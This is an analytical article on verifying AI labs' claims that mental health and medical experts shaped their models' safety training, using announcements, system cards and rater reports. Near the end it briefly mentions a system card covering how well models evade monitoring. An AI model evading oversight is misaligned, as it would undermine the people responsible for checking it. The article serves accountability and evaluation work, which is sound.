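# How outsiders can check AI labs' claims that experts shaped their models' safety training

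## What labs claim when they say experts shaped a model

To build a chatbot, an AI lab first trains a language model on a very large body of text. In the next stage, post-training, the lab uses examples, ratings and written rules to shape how the model responds. In expert-informed safety training, people qualified in a relevant field, such as psychiatrists, physicians or biologists, have some input into how the model behaves in risky situations. Labs often announce such input, and they give the most detail for mental health and medicine. Outsiders usually have little evidence beyond the announcement.

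OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) begins with a typical claim, that the company "worked with more than 170 mental health experts" to help ChatGPT recognize distress, respond with care and guide people toward real-world support. The same sentence ends with a result, a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of the behavior OpenAI wanted.

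Read strictly, this commits OpenAI to very little. "Worked with" sets no minimum of hours or tasks, and "to help" gives the purpose of the work, not its outcome. Only a dash connects the experts to the 65 to 80 percent figure, so readers have to infer a causal link. Much further down, OpenAI explains that the clinicians did "one or more" of four things: they wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, analyzed the model's responses, rated responses for safety, or gave high-level guidance. It gives no number for any of the four. The opening sentence would be true whether all 170 wrote responses for months or three did all the writing and the rest joined a video call.

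On the same day, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's safety tests and known limits. The addendum mentions the 170 experts again, in almost the same words, but omits the four tasks.

Vague claims like this tend to become more specific when others repeat them. OpenAI credited a review of model responses to "psychiatrists and psychologists" without saying how many took part. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* attributes the review, of over 1,800 responses, to more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI has also used the same figure with different descriptions. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the size of the company's network as "more than 260 physicians" across 26 medical specialties. Seven weeks later, its *Working with the American Psychological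 Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) refers to "more than 260 mental health experts". The wording leaves open whether these are different groups or whether OpenAI relabeled physicians from all specialties as mental health experts.

### Where an expert can enter

How much an expert could have changed depends on where in the process the lab put them. In post-training, a lab typically gives the model example responses to imitate, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and the lab rewards the better ones. In a December 2025 post on users' well-being, Anthropic said that its standard of "appropriate" comes from feedback collected from people and from data it generated from its own thinking about the character of its model, Claude. An expert changes the model by changing the examples, the rewards or the rules behind them. Experts may also help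 users a good deal by changing the product around the model, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation) or a banner with a helpline number, but these changes aren't part of training.

A lab may mean, first, that experts shaped its written policy. OpenAI's taxonomies describe which responses the company does and doesn't want in a given kind of sensitive conversation. OpenAI uses them both to teach the model and to track its performance. A psychiatrist who gets one line changed, such as whether the model should flatly contradict a delusion or first ask about the fear behind it, could therefore change both the training and the published score. An hour of an expert's time probably has more influence here than anywhere else in the process. But in OpenAI's five-step account of its process, outside experts first appear at step three, to review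 definitions and policies, after the company has mapped the harms and begun to measure them. Reviewing a draft can mean rewriting it or simply approving it. Outsiders could tell which happened from dated drafts that included the experts' comments and the lab's answer to each.

A clinician can also write the reply that the model should have given. If the lab trains on such replies, the model learns their manner as well as their content, including how soon to ask about safety and how long to discuss a feeling before offering a hotline. The lab then has a dataset with authors and dates, and a log of the training run that used it. But labs can also use expert-written replies to test a model. For its June 2026 post, OpenAI had physicians write answers to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared those answers with the models' answers. As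 OpenAI describes it, the exercise measured the models and did not train them.

Ratings can also be used either to train a model or to evaluate it. When a clinician marks one response as better than another, the lab can use that preference in reinforcement learning, which moves the model toward what its rater pool (the people who write, score or compare responses for a lab) prefers. Or the lab can collect ratings after training to see whether the new model beats the old one. The 2025 review of 1,800 responses did this, comparing the new GPT-5 model with its predecessors. Ratings of a finished model cannot have shaped that model, although they may shape the next one. The rating sheets, the instructions to raters and especially the dates would show how the lab used the ratings.

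A rubric turns clinical judgment into a list of criteria, often with points. For example, an invented rubric for a message that hints at suicide might award five points for asking directly whether the person is safe tonight and deduct eight for describing a method. Labs can use rubric scores as rewards in training or only as a test. Rubrics can be unusually easy for outsiders to examine, because a lab can publish them whole. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, is openly licensed, so *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) could pick out 610 conversations relevant to mental health and compare 20 models on them. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now use HealthBench in their health testing. A lab can therefore report a score against physicians' criteria without consulting a physician itself. OpenAI's newest claim of this sort, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*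 (2026), also concerns a test, an open benchmark "developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts".

No lab can have clinicians read every response that a model produces in training and testing. Labs instead use automated graders, which are models that score another model's responses, usually against a rubric or taxonomy. OpenAI used them for the scores in its addendum. If a grader mistakes a warm reply for a safe one, the mistake will affect thousands of scores, and an expert who catches it can correct all of them at once. Outsiders can look for a table showing how often the grader and experts agreed on the same responses, and what the lab did about the disagreements. Anthropic's 2026 grant program for well-being research seeks evaluations whose makers check their graders against subject-matter experts. But when describing its own tests for sycophancy (telling users what they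 want to hear), Anthropic mentioned "human spot-checks" of the grading model and did not say whether those humans were clinicians.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make a model fail in their field. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, responds more safely to requests drawn partly from "adversarial human red-teaming", but a human red-teamer may be a toxicologist or just someone good at tricking chatbots. The lab could respond to a failure with new training data, a new rule or a filter, and a thorough record would include the failing prompt, the fix and a retest. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes outside specialists in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health testing the company's policies with difficult prompts. In its example from the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked at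 when Claude might give outdated information, and Anthropic then added a banner pointing users to authoritative sources, which didn't change the model itself.

An advisory council usually has the least direct role in training, since it can affect the model only through other people's decisions. Minutes and written recommendations would show what it contributed. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) gives one small example of a council's influence, on the tone of messages to parents.

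### Verbs and their objects

The other large labs make similar claims with different verbs, but what the verb applies to often matters more than the verb itself. Google's *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) uses the strong phrase "developed with clinical experts" for a "Help is available" panel that appears when a conversation suggests someone may need support. The update credits Google's own clinical, engineering and safety teams for the replies of Gemini, the model itself.

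Microsoft's description of how experts shaped its health assistant has changed. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) called the assistant "informed by" an external panel of over 230 physicians, who contribute expertise, safety feedback and "real-world perspective". By the product's preview, the panel had grown to over 250, and Microsoft's *Copilot Health* put the same "informed by" under a stronger label, "Built with clinicians". Microsoft's internal clinical team may justify that label, but the external panel doesn't. Microsoft's *Our values in operation* refers more vaguely to "hundreds of clinicians and external reviewers", without distinguishing the panel.

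Meta has claimed the most direct expert involvement in training. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company "collaborated with over 1,000 physicians to curate training data". The stated aim was more factual and comprehensive health answers, which is closer to capability than to safety. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) is about safety but makes a weaker claim, that Meta "sought feedback from" over 75 clinicians specializing in teen mental health, who reviewed responses to hundreds of prompts.

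OpenAI's most specific claim appears in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs over from earlier conversations. OpenAI says experts in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm helped inform decisions about when to create a summary, how much earlier context may be relevant, and how long the model should take it into account. By contrast, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) uses the phrase "working closely with experts" about a planned feature for alerting a trusted contact, but doesn't specify what the experts did.

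The right-hand column below gives the least that would make each statement true.

| Claim | Wording | Minimum that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "worked with" | Each of 170 clinicians did one of four tasks, once |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "with input from" | Some experts gave views on three named decisions |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | in-house experts "help inform" | Qualified staff gave opinions on how Claude should behave |
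| Jones Bell and Richardson (Google), April 2026 | "developed with" | Clinicians took part in designing a help panel |
| Gross and colleagues (Microsoft), March 2026 | "informed by" | Panel members commented and someone took note |
| Meta, April 2026 | "collaborated with" | Physicians helped select or check some training data |
| Meta, July 2026 | "sought feedback from" | Clinicians reviewed responses; no change need have followed yet |

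The tense of a claim also helps show whether the work is under way or only planned. Meta wrote that it is "using" the clinicians' feedback, so the work was still going on when it published. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention "will further inform" how it trains Claude, which is a plan. It uses the present tense for ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis helplines, saying that it feeds ThroughLine's insights to its training team. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm more vaguely cites "consultation with various external partners", which could mean as little as one phone call to each of two partners.

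None of this shows that the labs did only the minimum. In-house experts like those Anthropic and Google mention may well have more say over a model than any outside panel, because they are present when decisions are made. But the labs also pay them, so their approval counts for less as an independent check.

### Five claims in one

"Experts shaped our model" bundles together five claims, and an outsider needs to take them separately:

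- Existence: experts took part.
- Competence: they were qualified for the task.
- Amount: how much they did.
- Influence: their input changed something.
- Effect: the model behaves better.

Experts' credentials, their suitability for the task, the amount of work they did and its effect on training each need separate evidence. OpenAI's 170 clinicians included primary care practitioners as well as psychiatrists and psychologists, but a family doctor may not be the right judge of a reply to someone in a manic episode. A professor of psychiatry may have attended only two meetings. Clinicians may rate thousands of responses, but the training team may not open the ratings until after the model has shipped, if at all.

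A lab can also follow good advice and still end up with a model that applies it badly. Healthcare Dive reported on a 2026 study in which OpenAI's consumer health chatbot frequently underestimated serious conditions. In one case it advised a user with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when the user needed an emergency room. OpenAI already had its physician network by then, so having the network was not enough to prevent these errors, though the study doesn't show that the physicians did nothing.

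An improvement in a model does not reliably show that the experts were useful. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises, though they sometimes still struggle with fiction and roleplay about suicide. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show whether clinicians, engineers or simply more capable models produced it. OpenAI's October 2025 update also raised the model's score on sexual and exploitative content from 0.785 to 0.910, which could have happened without any psychiatrist's involvement.

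The five parts aren't quite a ranking by influence, either. One well-placed specialist can change a taxonomy in an afternoon, so a small amount of work can have a large influence.

### Evidence that discriminates

Much of what labs publish would look the same whether the experts had done a great deal or almost nothing. Call involvement substantive if the experts' work changed the model's training or the policies behind it, and nominal if it came to a few meetings or to feedback that nobody acted on. A piece of evidence discriminates between the two if it is much likelier under substantive involvement than under nominal involvement. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on a reader's belief:

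odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

This table covers two items, a headcount of experts and a published record of changes the lab made on expert advice. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. The last two columns show how strongly a reader would believe that the experts' involvement was substantive after seeing each item, first for a reader who starts undecided and then for one who starts skeptical.

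| Item published | Chance if substantive | Chance if nominal | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 22% |
| Record of changes | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 71% |

The number of experts consulted barely changes either reader's confidence that experts had substantive involvement, since almost any lab that has spoken to experts can count them. A record of changes raises both readers' confidence a lot, even though most labs with substantive involvement would not publish one. Because most would not, the lack of a record is only weak evidence against involvement. On these numbers, an undecided reader who finds no record should drop only from 50 to 42 percent.

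The conclusion depends on the 3 percent figure, which could rise once labs know that outsiders look for records of changes, because something that resembles one is easy to write. If 15 percent of labs with nominal involvement did so, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2, and a reader who started undecided would end up 67 percent confident that the experts' involvement was real. The figure is more likely to stay low if outsiders look for details that are hard to invent and easy to check, such as the model's old response, the objection and who raised it, the new rule, the date, and the retest. A list of the advice the lab rejected would also help, because a lab that picks its own examples can nearly always find one good story.

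The labs' published accounts so far fall well short of this. OpenAI lists three decisions in its account of safety summaries, but doesn't say what the experts recommended on any of them or what it would have done without their advice. Meta says it is using its clinicians' feedback to make Meta AI acknowledge a teenager's feelings when pointing to support and avoid shutting the conversation down too abruptly. Both changes are sensible, but a competent in-house writer might have proposed either. Anthropic's election example is stronger evidence of expert influence because it identifies the partner, the problem and the change, but the change was to a banner rather than to the model's training.

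The same evidence can also be a good test of one part of a claim and almost useless for testing another. If twenty named clinicians confirm to a reporter that they took part, that nearly settles whether experts were involved, but most of them may not know whether anyone used their work. A dated taxonomy containing a psychiatrist's correction is strong evidence of influence, but someone would still have to test the model to find out whether that influence had any effect.

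## Reading the system card and the announcement side by side

A lab often publishes an announcement and a system card on the same day, about the same update, for different readers. The announcement has the figures the lab most wants people to repeat. The card has more of the tables. Anyone checking a claim about experts should open both and, for every number, find:

1. the version of the model it describes
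2. the baseline, meaning what the lab compared that version with
3. the conversations the lab tested it on
4. who or what graded the responses
5. whether it is a rate (the share of responses that failed) or a relative change (how much that share fell).

People most often misread the last item. A drop in the failure rate from 50 percent to 25 percent is a 50 percent reduction, and so is a drop from 2 percent to 1 percent.

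### The October 2025 figures

The headline reduction of 65 to 80 percent is OpenAI's own estimate from production traffic, meaning real conversations with ChatGPT users. The range covers separate estimates for different categories, from 65 percent for both psychosis and mania and self-harm to about 80 percent for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. A response counts as a failure if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomies. The baseline, which appears only in a footnote, is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, 2025.

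Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o, rather than with the previous GPT-5, and found that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses. OpenAI also had automated graders score the new model and the previous GPT-5 on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area, and published the results as pass rates.

Pass rates have to become failure rates before they can sit beside the other figures. On mental health, the share of compliant responses rose from 27 to 92 percent, so the share that failed fell from 73 to 8 percent. That is a fall of 65 points out of 73, or about 89 percent. (The 65 points have nothing to do with the 65 percent reduction in production traffic, though a hurried reader could easily take one for the other.)

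| | Production estimate | Clinicians' comparison | Automated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-5 of August 15 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of August 15 |
| Conversations | Real traffic | Hard cases | Hard cases, over 1,000 per area |
| Grader | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Models |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer failures | 39% fewer (n=677) | 27% to 92% pass, about 89% fewer failures |
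| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (n=630) | 77% to 91% pass, about 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (n=507) | 50% to 97% pass, about 94% fewer |

The figures in each row have different baselines, so they don't show, for instance, that the automated graders were about twice as generous as the clinicians. If every reduction were measured on one scale, the new model would have 61 percent of GPT-4o's failures on psychosis and mania and 35 percent of the August GPT-5's. The August model would then have failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives 1.4 times for self-harm and 2.9 times for emotional reliance.

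That could be true, since newer models sometimes get worse at particular things. More likely, the figures aren't comparable, because real traffic is mostly easier than a set of hard cases and a clinician's standards may differ from an automated grader's. OpenAI could have settled this by having the clinicians also rate the August model, or by publishing GPT-4o's automated scores.

The experts graded only the comparison with GPT-4o, which shows the smallest reduction in all three areas. The announcement's opening sentence instead mentions the 170 experts alongside the 65 to 80 percent reduction, which did not come from their grading. Digital Watch's headline, *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*, overstates the result further, because "up to 80%" applies only to emotional reliance and a response can fall short of a taxonomy without being unsafe.

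The production estimate also reflects changes other than training. OpenAI attributes the fall in self-harm failures to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, and around the same time it began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting can lower the failure rate in real traffic without any change to the models themselves.

### What the card adds

The addendum repeats the 65 to 80 percent figure in its introduction, but its tables contain neither that figure nor the clinicians' results. They contain only automated scores, which rise from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance. These scores match the percentages in the announcement once the last digit is dropped.

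The announcement and the addendum describe the 92 percent figure differently. In the announcement, it is the share of responses "compliant with our desired behaviors". In the addendum, it is the share that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A curt reply that gives a hotline number and ends the conversation may break no policy and still be far from what a psychiatrist would want. If the addendum's definition is accurate, the automated scores are better evidence that the model stopped giving disallowed responses than that it learned to respond well.

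The self-harm scores don't match. In the announcement they rise from 77 to 91 percent. The addendum has two self-harm tests, one on users' intent, where the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and one on requests for instructions, where it rose from 0.805 to 0.890. The announcement's figures can't be an average of the two, because both tests started above 77 percent. The announcement's scores must come from another test or another way of scoring, and OpenAI doesn't explain which. The improvement looks larger in the announcement, where failures fell by about 61 percent, than in the addendum, where they fell by 47 and 44 percent.

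The addendum also shows a small decline in factual performance that OpenAI left out of the announcement. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the updated model's accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and its hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. This has little to do with mental health, but readers will find this sort of side effect only in a system card.

### What is missing, and what OpenAI concedes

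The most important missing number is the absolute failure rate in production. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages, or 500 per million, contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the August model fell short on 10 percent of those, a 65 percent reduction would take the failures from 50 to about 18 per million messages. If it fell short on 1 percent, they would go from 5 to about 2. Both cases fit the announcement, but a regulator would probably treat them very differently.

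The clinicians' figures have the same gap, and there it also affects how much confidence the result deserves. OpenAI didn't publish how the 677 responses on psychosis and mania were split between the two models, or how many of each model's responses were bad. Suppose the split was about even. If GPT-4o did badly on 80 percent of its responses, a 39 percent reduction is far too large to be luck. If it did badly on 10 percent, the clinicians would have counted roughly 34 bad responses from GPT-4o and 21 from the other model, and chance alone could produce a difference that large about one time in sixteen.

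OpenAI also didn't publish the prompts or the full taxonomies, so outsiders can't check whether the hard cases resemble real ones or decide whether they agree with OpenAI's definition of a good answer. The clinicians themselves agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI is quite open about some other limits. It chose conversations likely to draw out bad responses, so the 73 percent failure rate of the August model doesn't describe ordinary use. It warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. It also admits that conversations about psychosis or suicide are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

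About one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a hypothetical detector caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the rest, it would flag 90 real cases and about 500 false ones in a million messages. The failure rate among flagged messages would then depend heavily on the false ones, where the model has little to get wrong. If OpenAI adjusted its detector between August and October, part of the 65 percent could come from that adjustment. Using the same detector for both periods would mostly remove this concern, but the announcement doesn't say whether OpenAI did so.

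Choosing hard cases can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. If a model fails at random in one conversation in ten, and testers rerun it on 100 conversations it failed, it will fail only about ten of them. That looks like a 90 percent improvement, even though the model hasn't changed. Real failures are less random, so the effect is smaller. Rerunning the old model on the finished test shows how much smaller, and OpenAI's later system cards include such a rerun.

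### Following a measure from card to card

Two weeks after the October announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) scored the same two versions of GPT-5 again. The table shows each card's scores for the August and October versions and the drop in failures calculated from those scores.

| Test | October card | Fall in failures | November card | Fall in failures |
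|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 to 0.926 | 90% | 0.251 to 0.944 | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 95% | 0.688 to 0.986 | 96% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 to 0.933 | 47% | 0.893 to 0.893 | 0% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 to 0.890 | 44% | 0.858 to 0.943 | 60% |

The mental health result holds up well. The August model did just as badly the second time, so bad luck in the choice of cases doesn't explain its low score. On emotional reliance, the August model scored 18 points higher the second time although nobody had changed it, so the test, the grader or chance accounts for much of its low score in October. The improvement on self-harm intent disappeared. OpenAI doesn't explain any of these shifts, and a reader of only one card wouldn't know that the scores could move so much.

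GPT-5.1 Instant, the model introduced in the November card, then scored 0.883 on mental health, down from 0.944 for the October version of GPT-5, and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from 0.986. OpenAI called these slight regressions. In October it had described progress as a fall in failures, and measured that way, failures roughly doubled on the mental health test and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers should use the same measure for declines as for improvements, especially if the lab has switched between scores and failure rates.

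OpenAI had some evidence from real use that suggested a smaller problem. Before launch, it ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. The tests suggested a slight improvement on mental health, a decline on emotional reliance and no change on self-harm, all with low statistical confidence. The card reports the direction of each change but no rates. It also has no new comparison by clinicians, which matters because the October ratings were of a model that OpenAI was already replacing.

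OpenAI said its next release, GPT-5.2, had higher scores on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

By August 2026, OpenAI had changed how it tests for mental health and emotional reliance. *GPT-5.6* (2026) no longer lists them among the standard tests, which score a model's final response in a fixed conversation. OpenAI now measures them, along with self-harm, in simulated conversations where an artificial user reacts to each of the model's messages. This is probably a better test, since real crises don't follow a script. But the score is now the share of all the model's messages that break no policy, so one terrible reply among twenty good ones lowers the score by only about five points.

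OpenAI warns in the card against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, so the difference between the October 2025 mental health score of 0.926 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.981 can't establish progress. Within the card, the self-harm score fell from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model, to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This means the share of bad messages tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. If bad messages occurred independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one in a run of ten replies would rise from about 29 to 65 percent. They probably cluster, so the true figures are likely lower. OpenAI reported the drop in the self-harm score as statistically significant, but said it saw no matching increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users.

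OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the simulated conversations and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. But Sol had scored worse on self-harm than the model before it, so a model could comfortably beat Sol's 0.901 and still do worse than the one people were using in June.

Two cards from October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, list the simulated conversations and add MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's open benchmark. Outsiders can run an open benchmark on old and new models alike, which makes it easier to compare them. The card for the latest models, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the seven highlights at the start of that card, which cover matters such as cybersecurity,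 AI self-improvement and how well the models evade monitoring. None of them concerns mental health, so anyone following the 2025 claim has to look for mental health results further in.

Comparing different labs' cards is even harder. OpenAI's mental health scores come from cases its own models got wrong, judged against its own policies. A higher score on a card from Anthropic or Google could mean a safer model, an easier test or a looser policy, and a reader could tell which only if all five checklist items matched. Only a shared test avoids this problem, such as Transluce's, in which simulated users had the same kinds of conversations with models from all three companies.

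### The May 2026 figures

OpenAI's post on safety summaries, the notes that carry warning signs over from earlier conversations, does worse on the checklist than the October announcement. It reports that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It doesn't identify the model, the grader or the baseline for these results.

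Without a starting rate, "improved by 50%" could mean at least three things. If a model gave the safe response 40 percent of the time, a relative improvement of 50 percent would raise that to 60 percent, while an improvement of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90 percent. If OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, as a reader might assume from its October figures, the new rate would be 70 percent.

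Because no model can be safe more than 100 percent of the time, a relative improvement of 50 percent requires a starting rate of about 67 percent or less, and an improvement of 50 percentage points requires one of 50 percent or less. On either reading, the earlier system failed at least a third of OpenAI's hard tests on suicide and self-harm, seven months after the company had announced large improvements in the same area. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the October tests were different, but it shows that the system still failed often when the danger had to be pieced together from a long conversation.

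For risks that emerge across several conversations, the post does name a model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and gives improvements of 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. By coincidence, clinicians reported a range of 39 to 52 percent in October. Someone searching for "39-52%" could easily credit psychiatrists with the May results, which OpenAI describes only as internal evaluations.

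The safety summaries received an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI doesn't say whether clinicians, other staff or a model gave these scores. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, the factuality average could mean that two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The second case would be alarming, because a summary may lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal or dangerous. OpenAI could rule it in or out by publishing how many summaries received each score.

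OpenAI also tested whether the summaries made ordinary responses worse. It found that users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without them, which is some evidence that the extra caution didn't affect everyday chats.

### Adler's demand for proof

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" the mental health problems affecting ChatGPT users and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, replied that month in a *New York Times* essay, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that Altman had offered little evidence and that OpenAI should prove its claim. Adler wrote that when OpenAI first decided against erotica, the problem was how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, which the company had no safe way to manage.

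Deepfake Watch also quotes his complaint about the October figures. OpenAI had published how common signs of psychosis and suicidal planning were among its users, but had not compared those rates with the past few months.

Altman had defended the new policy before the essay appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that he called it an example of allowing adults more freedom and said it did not mean a retreat from mental health safeguards. It also reported that the company said it was building a system to predict users' ages. An age check may keep teenagers out, but it doesn't address Adler's question of whether vulnerable adults are safe.

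Adler is right that one month's figures can't show a trend, but the trend he asked for would be hard to interpret by itself. The share of users showing signs of suicidal planning could rise because ChatGPT was harming people, because more people in trouble had started to use it, or because OpenAI had become better at detecting them. A falling share would be just as ambiguous. It would be more informative to have the model's failure rate in those conversations, measured each month with the same detector and taxonomies. OpenAI's 65 percent figure is roughly this kind of comparison, but it gives only a single relative change.

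OpenAI seems to have much of what it would need to publish the rest. It said in its November 2025 card that it keeps measuring undesired responses in real use after each launch, to estimate more precisely how common they are.

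## Checking who the experts were and how much they did

Existence, competence and amount are the parts of a claim that outsiders can check most directly, because they concern people and their work and not the inside of a model. Eight questions cover most of the ground:

1. Who were the experts, or how can someone else verify their credentials?
2. Did their specialties match the task?
3. In which countries do they practice, and in which languages did they work?
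4. Who recruited them, and how?
5. How much did they earn, and was it by the hour or by the item?
6. What do their contracts let them say in public?
7. What other financial ties do they have to the lab?
8. How many hours did each person work, or how many items did each complete?

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement partly answers questions 2 and 3, gives only totals for question 8, and leaves out the rest.

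### Names and credentials

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, illustrates what experts' names add. When HealthBench launched in May 2025, Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries worked on it. They helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the automated grader against human judgment, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Physicians also wrote their own answers for comparison with the models'.

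OpenAI named contributors in its HealthBench report, but when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it credited more than 260 physicians without naming them. The Becker's article *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* drew on the HealthBench report to list the names and employers of thirteen contributors at US health systems, including Stanford, Mount Sinai and UCSF. Anyone can look these doctors up in a state licensing register, find out their specialties, and call them.

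But thirteen people are only 5 percent of 262, and the report documents just their work on HealthBench. The evidence linking them to ChatGPT Health is a company spokesperson's statement to Becker's that "many of those same physicians" had taken part in both. "Many" could mean 50 or 250. The Becker's list also doesn't give anyone's role, so readers can't distinguish a doctor who wrote rubrics for months from one who graded responses for an afternoon.

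### Specialty, country and language

A medical license doesn't show that someone was right for a particular task. In 虎嗅网's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026, roughly "The doctors training large models can't keep going"), three Chinese doctors describe jobs in medical AI that they have since left. One had studied medicine for three years, skipped residency and worked for a year at a rural clinic. He then spent three years labeling hospital records, including those of lung cancer patients, for a model that proposed treatment plans. A headcount of clinicians would include him on the same terms as a senior oncologist. He may have been good at copying a tumor's size out of a record, but a lab would need someone else to judge the treatment plan.

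Academic teams can describe their experts' backgrounds and work in a few lines. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with electronic health records, lists its 11 clinicians by code, department and years of experience. Only one is a psychiatrist, so readers can see that the test would be weak support for a claim about mental health. The paper also explains that the clinicians were second-tier reviewers, who checked tasks built from other specialists' answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) groups its 14 clinicians, from seven Chinese hospitals, by role: two set the scope, seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes.

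An expert's country matters because good advice in one health system can be wrong in another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, drugs and helplines, and compared scores under the adapted criteria with scores under a plain translation. Where the wording of a criterion had changed, the verdict flipped 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent when the same thing was graded twice. A doctor who knows only American practice could therefore mark down a good Japanese answer, or approve one that sends a suicidal user to a helpline they can't call.

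OpenAI's "60 countries" is less informative than it looks. Most of its posts count the countries where its physicians *have practiced*, so a doctor who trained in Lagos and now works in Boston may count for both Nigeria and the United States. An even spread would put about four physicians in each country, and the real spread is probably very uneven. For a claim about safety in Portuguese, for example, it would be more useful to know how many Portuguese-speaking clinicians reviewed Portuguese responses.

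### Google's raters

Even when a rater pool includes real experts, questions can go to raters who don't know the subject. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for contractors who rated Google's Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions. Raters were originally supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in its subject. The new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field.

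Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording needn't make Gemini less accurate, since raters were scoring only what they understood. This defense is fair if whoever combines the scores keeps laypeople's ratings of formatting separate from specialists' ratings of details such as dosage, but Google didn't say whether anyone does this.

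Later accounts from workers are harder to reconcile with it. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. One of them, a writer by profession, said she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, which goes well beyond formatting. Another said he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and math, subjects he knew nothing about. A third said she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, and that the time allowed for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google again said that the ratings don't directly affect its models.

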